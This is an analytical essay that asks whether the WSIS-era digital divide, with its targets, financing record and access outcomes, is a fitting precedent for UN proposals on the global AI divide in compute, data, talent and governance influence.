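# The digital divide as a precedent for the global "AI divide"

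## The digital divide and the argument from precedent

The digital divide is the gap between people or countries in access to, use of and benefit from information and communication technology (ICT), which includes telephones, computers and above all the internet. Governments took it up as a worldwide problem at the United Nations World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Two decades later, UN bodies use much the same vocabulary to describe the AI divide, the gap between countries in the means to use, adapt, build and influence artificial intelligence. The shared wording implies that governments have faced such a problem before, agreed on what to do, and can do the same again. Judging that argument requires knowing what the older problem was and what governments promised to do about it.

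### Access, use and outcomes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development gives a standard definition of the digital divide in *Understanding the Digital Divide* (2001). It defines the divide as the gap between individuals, households, businesses and regions at different socio-economic levels, both in their opportunities to access the technology and in their use of the internet. According to van Dijk's *Digital Divide* (2017), studies between 1999 and 2002 concentrated on physical access, meaning who had a computer and a connection. In 2002 Eszter Hargittai pointed to large differences in skill among people who were already online, which she called the "second-level divide". Scholars have since added a third level. *Determinants of Internet skills, uses and outcomes*, by Scheerder, van Deursen and van Dijk, distinguishes access (the first level), skills and use (the second)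 and the tangible outcomes of use (the third).

Internet access depends on electricity, a device and the price of data as much as on network coverage. In *Breaking Barriers*, a page from the mobile operators' trade body, GSMA, a resident of Tegea, a village about 250 km north-west of Nairobi, recalls walking three hours to another town to charge her phone. She had a handset and a signal, but went online only occasionally until a charging booth opened in the village. A map of network coverage would have shown no gap in Tegea.

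Suppose every household in such a village had all of these. People could still differ in their skills and use. One farmer might look up the price of beans in the capital, while a neighbour who reads little, or reads only a language with few web pages, uses only voice messages. Even two farmers with equal access and skills, who both look up the price, could have different outcomes if one has a lorry and sells in the capital while the other must take what the trader at the gate will pay.

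People who live within internet coverage but do not go online make up what the industry calls the usage gap, and it is large. GSMA (2025) put the share of the world's population with mobile internet coverage at 96%, and counted 3.1 billion people, 38% of humanity, who had coverage and did not use it. In Africa, according to GSMA figures in WeeTracker's *Mobile Coverage Reaches 91% Of Africans Yet 1 Billion Remain Offline* (2026), nearly a billion people are in that position, and only about 9% of the population lives beyond the networks. (The operators build the networks, so they have some interest in showing that networks are no longer the obstacle.)

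Outcomes are harder to measure. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, found that people of higher social status gain more from being online because of what they achieve there rather than how much they use the internet. This was an early study in a field with few reliable measures, but it fits van Dijk's account of internet use. In some rich countries, people with less education now spend more time online than people with more. They spend it largely on entertainment, shopping and messaging, while the better educated make more use of applications that advance their work, studies or careers.

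Van Dijk also thinks the metaphor has misled people, because the inequalities are relative and keep changing, while "divide" suggests two groups separated by a fixed gap. In his account, once a technology takes off in a country, richer and better-educated people get physical access first and the gap widens. After a majority has it, the early groups near saturation, the others catch up and the gap narrows. Researchers disagree about what happens in the end. Some expect nearly everyone to get access, while others expect the better-off to stay ahead permanently because they will always get newer and more expensive devices first. A widening gap may therefore narrow later, and one year's figures are not enough to tell whether it will.

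### From the telephone to the internet

International concern about unequal access to telecommunications is older than the internet. In 1982 the member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, decided to set up a commission on the spread of telephone networks, chaired by the former British diplomat Sir Donald Maitland. The Independent Commission for World Wide Telecommunications Development's report, *The Missing Link* (1985), is better known as the Maitland report. The world then had some 600 million telephones, three-quarters of them in nine industrialised countries, and Tokyo had more than the whole of Africa. The commissioners found this unacceptable on grounds of common humanity and common interest, since new networks in poor countries would bring orders to equipment makers and traffic to operators in rich ones. They wanted virtually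 everyone to be within easy reach of a telephone by early in the twenty-first century. According to ITU, a conference in Arusha endorsed that aim. For rural areas, "easy reach" came to mean one telephone within two hours' walk, according to ITU's *The “Missing Link” and the Digital Divide*, a background article for the Tunis summit.

The Maitland commissioners made much of the later case for the internet when they wrote about the telephone. In the examples they collected, small farmers in Sri Lanka who could ring Colombo for the price of coconuts and fruit got 80% to 90% of the capital's price, up from 50% to 60%, and a group of Kenyan firms calculated that bad telephones cost them 5% of turnover. The Commission was more careful about whole economies. Countries with more telephones per head were richer, but it was not clear which caused which, and a model by Andrew Hardy of Stanford University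 suggested that the influence ran both ways. The commissioners did no original research because they lacked the time and money. They recognized that the benefits of a telephone depend on other services, since a call to a doctor achieves little if no vehicle can carry the patient or the medicine. They also considered the objection that the market could provide telephones without help, because telephone systems start to earn money as soon as they are installed. They thought this had some substance but was "only part of the story".

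The commissioners did not foresee the boom in mobile phones or the internet. By late 2005 there were around two billion mobile phones, and concern had shifted to computers and connections. The phrase "digital divide" came from the United States, where it first described inequality among Americans. ITU traces it to a 1998 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration on differences between households by income, age, education and place. Van Dijk dates the first official use to 1999, but the 1998 report has the phrase in its title. The phrase soon took on a wider meaning abroad. A UN working group on internet governance held that the divide included gaps in content, language and the capacity to use the technology, as well as in telephones and hardware. Some participants in the debate wanted to put mobile phones first because they thought the internet was less useful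 to poor people who could not read.

### What governments promised in Geneva and Tunis

Pascal Couchepin, the Swiss minister who presided over the Geneva phase, wrote in WSIS's *The Geneva Declaration of Principles and Plan of Action* that the phase had "placed a new subject on the agenda of international cooperation". The subject was not entirely new after Maitland, but more governments made promises about it at Geneva than ever before. According to Digital Watch's *Building the Information Society* (2003), 175 countries adopted the Geneva texts. The summit's texts all record political commitments rather than treaty obligations, and no court enforces them.

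The WSIS *Declaration of Principles* (2003) acknowledged that the benefits of information technology were unevenly distributed, both between developed and developing countries and within societies, and declared governments "fully committed to turning this digital divide into a digital opportunity for all". It described ICTs as tools, not an end in themselves, which could raise productivity, employment and the quality of life "under favourable conditions". It also called for "digital solidarity" at national and international level, though governments could not agree on whether a new fund should pay for it.

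WSIS's *Plan of Action* (2003) set ten targets for 2015. Governments were to connect villages; universities and schools; research centres; libraries, museums, post offices and archives; hospitals and health centres; and all government departments. They were also to adapt school curricula to the information society, bring television and radio to everyone in the world, and encourage online content in all the world's languages. The last target was for more than half of the world's inhabitants to have ICTs "within their reach".

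Eight of the ten targets concern connection or reach. The target on curricula concerns skills, the one on languages concerns use, and none measures outcomes. The governments called the targets "indicative", to be taken into account in national plans as circumstances allowed. ITU (2010) later complained that the targets were vague about which technologies counted. For example, a villager within reach of a shared telephone and a student with broadband at home might both satisfy the last target.

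In 2004, according to ITU's *The Digital Divide at a glance*, fewer than 3 Africans in 100 used the internet, against an average of one person in two in the G8 group of large industrial economies. Some 800,000 villages, home to about a billion people, had no connection to any ICT. Whether the divide was narrowing depended on how it was measured. According to ITU's *Is the Internet stuck?*, published just before the Tunis meeting, internet use in developing countries rose from 1.6 to 5.9 people per 100 between 2000 and 2004, and the ratio of the rate in developed countries to the rate in developing countries fell from 19.5 to 8.5. Over the same four years, the difference between the two rates grew from 30 percentage points to 43.6.

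At Tunis the governments reaffirmed the targets and said more about each party's obligations. WSIS's *Tunis Commitment* (2005) states that the international community "should take necessary measures" to ensure equitable and affordable access for all countries. It adds that infrastructure is not enough without human capacity and content in local languages. WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) states that "market forces alone cannot guarantee the full participation of developing countries" in the world market for ICT-based services. That statement concerns only the market for those services, and the same document credits private investors with a significant part in building networks. The governments asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a group of existing UN bodies, the UN Group on the Information Society, to coordinate the follow-up, but held that the work should not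 require any new operational bodies. UN agencies were to work within their existing approved resources, and the General Assembly was to review progress in 2015.

The table sets out the main dates from Geneva to the General Assembly's twenty-year review of the summit, which UN documents call WSIS+20.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2003 | Geneva phase of WSIS: Declaration of Principles and Plan of Action, with targets for 2015 |
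| March 2005 | Launch of the voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund in Geneva |
| November 2005 | Tunis phase of WSIS: Tunis Commitment and Tunis Agenda |
| 2009 | Closure of the Digital Solidarity Fund |
| 2015 | Target date of the Plan of Action; ten-year review by the General Assembly |
| September 2024 | UN advisory body on AI publishes *Governing AI for Humanity*; member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation |
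| 2025 | UN Secretary-General outlines a voluntary Global Fund for AI |
| 17 December 2025 | Conclusion of WSIS+20 |

### The argument from precedent

Some of the vocabulary of the AI debate comes from the summit. Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, institutions and equipment to do something themselves. The Geneva Declaration applies it to activities ranging from basic literacy to national research and the manufacture of ICT products. The Global North and the Global South are loose names for the richer, industrialised countries and the poorer, developing ones. They are only roughly geographical, since Australia belongs to the North. Governments at the summit mostly wrote of "developed" and "developing" countries, though the Tunis Agenda also refers to "North-South flows" of finance and "South-South cooperation". Both pairs of terms obscure large differences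 within countries. ITU noted in 2005 that wealthy Brazilian homes were more likely to have internet access than Norwegian homes, while in the low-income households that made up 85% of Brazil's homes, only about one person in twenty had it.

Compute is new to the list, as the summit's targets for villages and schools included nothing comparable. The term means the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train AI models on very large amounts of data and to run them every time they answer a user.

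UN bodies that compare the AI divide with the digital divide do so in passing, a phrase here and a recommendation there. Put in order, their reasoning seems to need three premises:

1. The AI gap is the same kind of gap as the digital divide.
2. The gap will not close without outside help, and access brings benefit to those who gain it.
3. States will jointly finance that help.

If all three hold, a common programme of access and capacity-building, modelled on the summit, is a fitting answer to the AI divide that governments can carry out. This is a reconstruction, as no UN text states the argument in this form. A diplomat might accept the conclusion on other grounds, such as fairness, without caring whether the internet is a good parallel.

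The premise that the two cases are alike concerns both the technologies and which of the three levels matters for each. It raises the question of whether a country whose citizens can use AI on their phones, but which has no compute of its own, is in the same position as a village without a telephone line. The premise about help and benefit combines two claims that can fail separately, since a gap might close without any help, and help might bring access without making people better off. The premise about money is a prediction about how governments will behave. A record of governments having paid is stronger evidence for it than a declaration that they "should" act.

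Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. Some credit markets with the spread of mobile phones and doubt that outside help is necessary. Others think the real issue in AI is control over who owns the models and sets the terms of their use, so they reject the comparison to a lack of connections. Some governments accept that the gap is real and that poorer countries need assistance, but oppose any new fund to pay for it.

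## Whether the AI divide is the same kind of gap

UN bodies have not settled on one meaning for the "AI divide". Some of their texts treat it as the digital divide extended to a newer technology. Others use the term for a shortage of the means to build, test and steer AI, which a country could have even if all its citizens used chatbots every day. The comparison with the internet fits the first meaning much better than the second.

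### From "digital divide" to "AI divide"

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) borrows the idea of the digital divide most openly. It is the work of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that the UN Secretary-General formed in October 2023. The Advisory Body feared that "widening digital divides" would keep most of the world from sharing in AI's benefits. Its discussion of economic effects uses both terms within a page. It says that AI will not relieve poverty without an effort to close the digital divide, and that developing countries need investment in digital infrastructure "to bridge the AI divide".

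According to the Advisory Body, countries on the wrong side of the AI divide lack talent, compute and data, and often the electricity and internet connections that all three depend on. Its members thought every society needs people who understand what AI can and cannot do, but not every society needs computer scientists to build its own models. They called it "unrealistic to promise access to compute" that the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire. They proposed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide", partly through a Global Fund for AI. Like the summit's targets, this would set a minimum, and the gap between the top and the bottom could still grow.

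The Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in the same month, only repeats the older framing. The first of its five objectives is to close all digital divides, while AI comes under the fifth, on international governance. Capacity-building links the two. In a 2025 report on financing AI capacity-building, the UN Secretary-General listed compute, data sets, AI models and digital literacy among the "foundations" of AI. Only digital literacy would have been familiar to delegates at the Geneva summit in 2003. The text that governments adopted at WSIS+20 in December 2025 also has separate headings for digital divides and for AI, so the summit's follow-up now covers both.

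*Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)*, published by the G20's think tank network, T20 South Africa, describes the AI divide as a faster and costlier version of the digital divide. According to the paper, closing it requires billions in investment, the technology needed to catch up keeps changing, and the divide could be more disruptive. These are differences of degree, so the analogy still holds.

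The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. In its first report, published in July 2026, the Panel initially defined the AI divide in terms of access alone, as what separates those with AI from those without it. It then argued that besides access, a country needs infrastructure, the ability to train and keep skilled people, and a government able to understand, guide and regulate the technology. The Panel concluded that the divide "goes beyond the connectivity gap" and concerns the capacity to influence how AI develops (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

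The Panel traced the economic effects of AI from access, through adoption by firms and diffusion across the economy, to outcomes. Researchers on the digital divide had already described much the same sequence as three levels: access, use and outcomes. Influence over the technology itself is an addition to those levels, since a person could have excellent access, skills and results without any say in how the internet works.

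### The count of 118 countries

Influence is hard to measure, and one figure UN bodies use for it is based on which governments have joined which initiatives. The Advisory Body checked which of the 193 member states were party to each of seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). It found that 118 countries were party to none of the seven, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western states.

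The choice of sample accounts for some of this. The Advisory Body left out the UN's own work, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It also left out regional initiatives, and did not count a state as a participant merely because it belonged to the African Union or the European Union. Only the G7 members were party to all seven initiatives, and no other country could have been, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own. Absence also does not always mean exclusion, since Brazil and China endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the later one from Seoul. The Advisory Body conceded that the initiatives were not always comparable and expected its analysis to be out of date within months.

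The Scientific Panel later put the finding more strongly, saying that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions" and crediting the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. That does not follow from the count. Only 75 states are outside the 118, and 121 states voted or abstained when the General Assembly approved the Panel's own members, so at least 46 of the 118 took part. Admittedly, a vote gives a country little influence. In a policy brief, UNCTAD (2025) more defensibly described AI governance as fragmented and "led by a handful of countries".

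### Connections, compute, data and talent

Whether the two gaps are alike also depends on what is missing in each. The table compares an internet connection with the three things on the Advisory Body's list.

| | Connection | Compute | Data | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Networks, handsets and power, with the cost spread over many users | Tens of millions of dollars or more to train a large model; much less to adapt one | Mainly the work of collecting, cleaning and labelling | Education, salaries and research posts |
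| Supplier | Local operators, often with foreign equipment | A few cloud firms, relying on a few chip firms | Local people and institutions, though foreign organisations hold many major data sets | Universities and employers |
| Ageing | Slow for cables and masts | Fast | Slow for language, fast for prices or pests | Skills need regular renewal |
| Rental | Yes, by subscription | Yes, through cloud services | Yes, by licence | Yes, by contract or secondment |
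| Withdrawal | An operator or government can cut the line | A supplier, or its government, can end the rental | Difficult once a country holds its own copy | People can emigrate |

Compute fits the digital divide precedent least well. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a three-month training run using rented processors, when owning them would have cost many times less. But purchased processors can lie idle or go out of date quickly. A donor who pays for a cluster of AI chips may therefore have to pay again before long, unlike one who pays for a telephone mast, which will work for years.

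The choice of suppliers is also narrow. According to the Scientific Panel, several steps of the supply chain are each dominated by one company with 80% or more of the world market: ASML for the most advanced chip-making machines, TSMC for making leading-edge chips and NVIDIA for designing AI chips. The three largest cloud providers together have over 60% of their market. The Panel's members wrote of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", and governments can use similar power over the models themselves. Shortly before the Panel reported, the US government restricted access to advanced models. It soon lifted the restrictions, but by then they had led to calls in India to speed up the country's own AI programme.

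The gaps in data and talent are closer to the problems the summit dealt with. At Geneva, governments promised to encourage online content in all the world's languages, and AI developers face a similar problem. By the Panel's figures, a little over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. The Advisory Body traced around half of the leading data sets in health care to a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. Outsiders can help pay for new data, but much of the raw material, such as recorded speech, clinic records and soil measurements, has to come from the country itself. Skills are an even older concern, as countries already had difficulty keeping trained people at home before AI.

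The AI divide also includes the older digital divide. The Advisory Body asked about 70 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, the importance of thirteen factors that made it harder for poorer countries to use AI. Technological and communications infrastructure averaged 4.46 and compute 4.44, effectively a tie with so few respondents. The loss of trained people to other countries averaged 4.37, and access to existing models came eighth, at 3.93. The ratings suggest that these experts still see a lack of dependable power and internet connections as a major obstacle.

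### Where the compute is

In 1985 the Maitland Commission found that three-quarters of the world's telephones were in nine countries. The Scientific Panel found that in 2025 the United States alone had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, while China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. The development of notable models was less concentrated, with 59 from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else.

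The compute figures cover only publicly known clusters, and they record where the machines are, not who uses them. A farmer in Kenya got no benefit from a telephone in Tokyo, but he can now get answers to his questions within seconds from a cluster in Virginia. To that extent, the comparison with 1985 makes the new gap look worse than it is.

The AI divide also groups countries differently, with much of the North on the same side as the South in compute and control. The 10% includes whatever Europe, Japan and Canada have. The Panel's members observed that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Even where rich governments have set up oversight, it can be thin. OECD figures in Boechat (2026), *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, show that 83% of the organisation's member countries have bodies responsible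 for the public sector's use of AI, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

In 2024, the Advisory Body described a more traditional divide, between developed and developing countries. It stated that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, and that only one African country had a cluster in the top 300. It took these figures from TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, and admitted in a footnote that this was a proxy, since most such machines lack the graphics processors that advanced AI requires.

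The statement also depends on whether China counts as a developing country. China negotiates at the UN alongside the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, and elsewhere in its report the Advisory Body used investment figures that class China as one. But if China counts, the developing world had no cluster in the top 100 in 2024 and at least 15% of the compute on the Panel's list a year later, which is hard to explain. The lists differ, but more likely the Advisory Body was not counting China as a developing country when it wrote about compute. Without China, the other developing countries share the last 10% with most of the rich world.

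In van Dijk's account, a digital divide narrows as the leading group nears saturation. The AI divide may not narrow this way, because compute has no obvious saturation point. Developers with more of it can train larger models and serve more users. A gap in influence may be even harder to narrow. If influence depends on a country's share of the world's compute, one country can gain it only as another loses it, so no common programme could give every country more. But Senegal can gain the ability to test models in its own languages without taking it from any other country.

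### A country with access and no compute

Suppose a country of ten million people has good mobile coverage but no data centre that can run a large model. A foreign company sells access to a leading model at a price nearly everyone can afford. Students use it for homework, clinics use it to draft letters, and the agriculture ministry uses it to build an advice line for farmers. By the Panel's initial definition, which was based on access, this country has no AI divide. The country may do well on use and outcomes too, if farmers follow the advice and their harvests improve.

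Now suppose the company retires the version of the model behind the advice line. The new version is better in English but worse in the main local language, and it gives the wrong dose for a common pesticide. This is a realistic danger, since the Scientific Panel reported that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable training data. The ministry has nobody who could have tested the new version beforehand, no copy of the old one, and no processors to run it on. It can complain, but ten million people are a small market, so the company may have little reason to respond. On the Panel's wider account, the gap already existed while the service worked, although nobody had reason to notice it.

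Poor countries relied on foreign suppliers long before AI, buying their telephone exchanges abroad. The Geneva Declaration included the manufacture of ICT products in capacity-building, though none of the summit's targets measured it. But once installed, an exchange was in the buyer's own country and kept switching calls even if the manufacturer lost interest, whereas a model that runs on a foreign company's servers works only as long as the company provides it. The internet is somewhere between the two, since its cables within a country are domestic but carry mostly foreign services.

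### Ownership and dependence

Some critics think this dependence is the main problem and that a programme to widen access would make it worse. Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, makes this argument in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026), an article on the Panel's July report. He thinks the UN treats the exclusion of countries from the AI economy as the problem, when it should ask who controls that economy. He argues that spreading AI quickly is a different objective from reducing concentration, because it brings new users and investment to the companies that already dominate. A country whose own firms build its data centres may still rely on NVIDIA's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models. He expects the proposed Global Fund for AI to lead to the same dependence if large technology companies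 contribute the compute and the models.

An essay in Tech Policy Press makes the related complaint that the Advisory Body's approach draws attention away from where data centres are, which laws govern them and who directly controls them. Other writers speak of "digital colonialism", by analogy with colonies that exported raw materials and bought back the finished goods. In AI, the raw material is data.

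UN officials accept much of the diagnosis. UNCTAD has written that, where regulation adapts slowly, much of the developing world's population has no influence over where technology is heading but may still suffer the consequences. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned in a United Nations statement on the Panel's report that AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". The disagreement is mostly about remedies, on which McNeil offers less. He wants reforms that would redistribute control over compute, data and models, but grants that the UN cannot impose them. He also does not show that the country in the example would have been better off without its advice line. A government might reasonably accept some dependence in return for better harvests, if it knew it was doing so.

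One reply to the critics is that self-sufficiency is the wrong standard. Digital Watch's *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap* describes a paper for the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting, which argues that no country can realistically build every part of the AI supply chain alone. The paper recommends combining selective investment at home with trusted partners abroad. This is sensible advice for a country that has something to offer a partner, but less useful to one that can only buy.

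Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough compute can download, run and adapt, offer better protection against withdrawal. As the Scientific Panel noted, a government that runs such a model itself can keep sensitive data at home, and the producer cannot revoke access. The ministry in the example could have kept the old version if it had built its advice line on an open-weight model. However, users can also remove the safeguards, and the producer cannot see or stop misuse. A country that has downloaded one model also has no say over the next, which the developer may decide not to release. Because of that risk, the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, proposes that public policy ensure the survival of at least one fully open-source model close to the frontier, supported by public money for compute and skills.

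A Panel brief of November 2026 considered what countries without frontier models can do. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel's members said that a country can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. They thought a country could adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. They also thought data had the highest reuse value of these investments and currently attracted the least money. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, adds that AI applications for specific tasks have brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, and that a country can use test questions written with native speakers to check how a model performs in its own languages.

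This partly restores the case for comparing the AI divide with the digital divide. Training people, collecting local data and testing models are the kind of work the summit called capacity-building, and a country can do them without first catching up with the United States in compute. This work would have helped the ministry a great deal, but would have given it little influence over what the leading companies build next, which was the wider gap the Panel had described in July. A supplier can also still withdraw rented compute.

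Morocco is trying a mix of these routes. Its government plans to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030, according to Boechat. In September 2026 its digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced two tools that transcribe speech and recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. The tools would give Moroccans a service that fits the way they speak. The terms of the arrangement, such as who keeps the recordings and whether the ministry could keep running the tools without Mistral, will determine how much less dependent the country becomes.

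## What efforts to widen internet access achieved

In 2005, the year of the Tunis summit, ITU counted about one billion internet users, some 16% of the world's population. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76%, now use the internet and that 2 billion do not. This growth happened without the large international programme that some delegates had hoped for. The Digital Solidarity Fund, the nearest thing to one, closed after four years. The growth seems to weaken the premise that the gap will not close without outside help, although we can learn little from a world average about the poorest countries or about what people gained by going online.

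### How far the gap closed

In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Even 32% is a large increase, since fewer than 1% of people were online in 2005 in the least developed countries, a group that overlaps heavily with the low-income one. The gap between high-income and low-income countries is 61 percentage points, compared with 43.6 between developed and developing countries in 2004, but the ratio has fallen from 8.5 to 1 in 2004 to about 3 to 1. Today's low-income countries are only the poorest part of what ITU then called the developing world, so a like-for-like comparison would show a smaller gap today.

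In GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), the usage gap (people who have mobile coverage but don't use mobile internet) and the 4% of people without coverage add up to about 3.4 billion people, compared with the 2.1 billion ITU counted as offline in 2025. Much of the difference comes from definitions. GSMA counts only people who use mobile internet on their own device as connected, so a woman who borrows her husband's phone can be online by ITU's definition and still be in GSMA's usage gap. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026) shows the usage gap falling, but it is still almost ten times the size of the coverage gap.

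Africa's usage gap, the share of people who have mobile internet coverage but don't use it, grew by nearly 20 points between 2015 and 2024 to reach 64%, according to GSMA data reported in TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. The gap grew mostly because new masts extended coverage. When a network reaches a village where nobody has a smartphone, everyone there is added to the usage gap. The share of Africans without coverage fell from 41% to 9% over the same period, while the figures imply that the share using mobile internet rose from about 15% to 27%. The main obstacle to use was the price of a handset, and only 24% of Africans owned a smartphone, against 56% of people worldwide.

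Governments met some of the summit's targets for 2015 and missed others. The broadest was to put ICTs within reach of more than half the world's people. Governments met it if being within range of a mobile signal counts, but the share of people using the internet passed half only in 2018, by ITU's estimate at the time. The UN's E-Government Survey of 2014 found that every member state had a national website, although the target for government websites also covered local departments. Governments fell far short on schools. UNESCO's Global Education Monitoring Report for 2023 found that only 40% of the world's primary schools had an internet connection. Progress was fastest where customers paid for the equipment themselves and slower where a ministry had to pay, except on websites, which are cheap.

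### Markets, regulators and outside help

The case for crediting markets with wider access is strong. Mobile accounts for 84% of broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries, according to GSMA, and private companies built most of those networks. Unlike a fixed telephone, prepaid mobile service doesn't require a wire to each home or a customer who can be trusted with a monthly bill. Customers buy small amounts of credit in advance, so the operator takes no risk of default and can sell to people with no bank account or fixed income. Competition then brings the price down. Under Myanmar's state monopoly, a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. In 2014 two foreign companies, Telenor and Ooredoo, began selling them for about $1.50, and within a few years most adults had a phone.

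Customers also gained from these networks without any development programme. In *The Digital Provide* (2007), the economist Robert Jensen studied sardine fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, as mobile coverage spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. Before they had phones, fishermen would land at a beach with no buyers left and dump their catch, while buyers a few miles away went short. Once they could call ahead from the sea, this waste almost disappeared. Their profits rose by 8% on average, and consumer prices fell by 4%. The phone companies built the towers to make money, and the fishermen paid for their own phones. Jensen's study is therefore evidence that access brings benefits and does not require outside help.

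Defenders of public action reply that governments created these markets. Myanmar's cheap SIM cards arrived because its government issued new licences, which also required the winners to cover most of the country within five years. Governments allocate radio frequencies, and regulators can make an established operator connect its rivals' calls. *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Africa and Latin America* (Scott Wallsten, 2001) compared 30 countries between 1984 and 1997. More competition was associated with more telephone lines and cheaper local calls. Selling the state company brought little benefit by itself, but more where the country also had an independent regulator.

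This is good evidence that markets need government, but it gives less support to the argument from precedent, because that argument's premise concerns outside help and most of these governments were making rules for their own markets. Foreign public money did play a part. Celtel, a company founded in 1998 that built networks in more than a dozen African countries, had the British government's development investor and the World Bank's investment arm among its early shareholders. They bought shares in the hope of a profit, which is very different from contributing to a solidarity fund.

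Markets have done least for the poorest places. According to ITU, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 1.2% of average income worldwide and 6.1% in the least developed countries. ITU cites 2% as a widely recognised limit for affordability. More competition may not help much there, because no company will build a mast in a village whose customers cannot together pay for the diesel to run it.

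### Levies, telecentres and laptops

Governments usually use universal service funds to extend service to places that companies would not otherwise serve. They take a levy from telecoms companies, often 1% or 2% of revenue, and use it to subsidise service in those places. Many funds collected the money but did not spend it. GSMA surveyed 64 funds in 2013 and found more than $11 billion unspent, with over a third of the funds having paid out nothing. GSMA's members pay the levies, so it had a reason to publicise the waste. But the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which wanted the funds used rather than abolished, also found some $408 million unspent in Africa at the end of 2016.

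Chile's fund shows that the design can work. The government listed rural places without a telephone, grouped them, and offered the subsidy for each group to the company that asked for the least. According to Björn Wellenius's *Closing the Gap in Access to Rural Communication* (2002), about $22 million of subsidy drew some $140 million of private investment and brought payphones to around 6,000 localities. The share of Chileans living in places without any telephone fell from 15% in 1994 to 1% in 2002. Some companies asked for no subsidy, which suggests that officials had overestimated how many places companies would not serve without one. Chile also had a capable regulator and competing companies, and many of the countries with idle funds lacked one or the other.

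Public access centres, such as libraries, telecentres and internet cafés, were the other common way to widen access at the time of the summit. The University of Washington's Global Impact Study, which ran from 2007 to 2012, surveyed about 5,000 of their users in Bangladesh, Brazil, Chile, Ghana and the Philippines. More than half had first used the internet at such a centre, and for about a third it was still their only access. Large majorities reported benefits for their education and their contact with family and friends, but fewer reported gains in income. These results rely on users' own accounts and probably leave out people who stopped going because they got nothing out of it. The study is good evidence that the centres helped people start using the internet, but it cannot show how much better off users were than similar people who never went.

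One Laptop per Child, a non-profit organisation that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a more ambitious plan to give every child in poor countries a cheap, sturdy computer of their own. Peru was its largest customer. *Technology and Child Development* (2012), by Julian Cristia and colleagues, reported a randomised trial in some 320 rural Peruvian primary schools, hardly any of which had internet access. The schools with laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the comparison schools. After about 15 months, the trial found no effect on enrolment or on test scores in mathematics and language, but some improvement in tests of general reasoning.

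The laptop programme is the clearest case in the record of wider access bringing almost none of the benefits that its backers had promised. *Laptops in the Long Run*, by Santiago Cueto, Diether Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, uses records from 531 schools over ten years, which allows time for effects that might not show up in examinations after 15 months. The laptops had no significant effect on academic performance, on whether pupils finished school or on whether they went to university, and there was some sign that pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. Pupils did become better at using computers. Their teachers had received some training, but they made little use of the laptops in class and were no more skilled with them than other teachers.

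### Faster connections

Evidence on whole economies is more encouraging, though disputed. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied how employment changed across 12 countries when undersea cables from Europe arrived around 2010. They compared towns already on their country's main land network, which got much faster internet when a cable landed, with towns off the network, which did not. In their three sets of survey data, fast internet raised the chance of having a job by 3.1%, 6.9% and 13.2%. The new jobs were largely skilled, but people with little schooling also gained.

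In a 2024 comment on the paper, David Roodman reanalysed the data and found that the results largely did not hold when he changed how the survey locations were mapped or how close to a cable a place had to be to count as connected. Fast internet may still have created jobs, but the best-known estimate of its effect is much less reliable than its frequent citation suggests, and too uncertain for a finance minister to plan a budget around.

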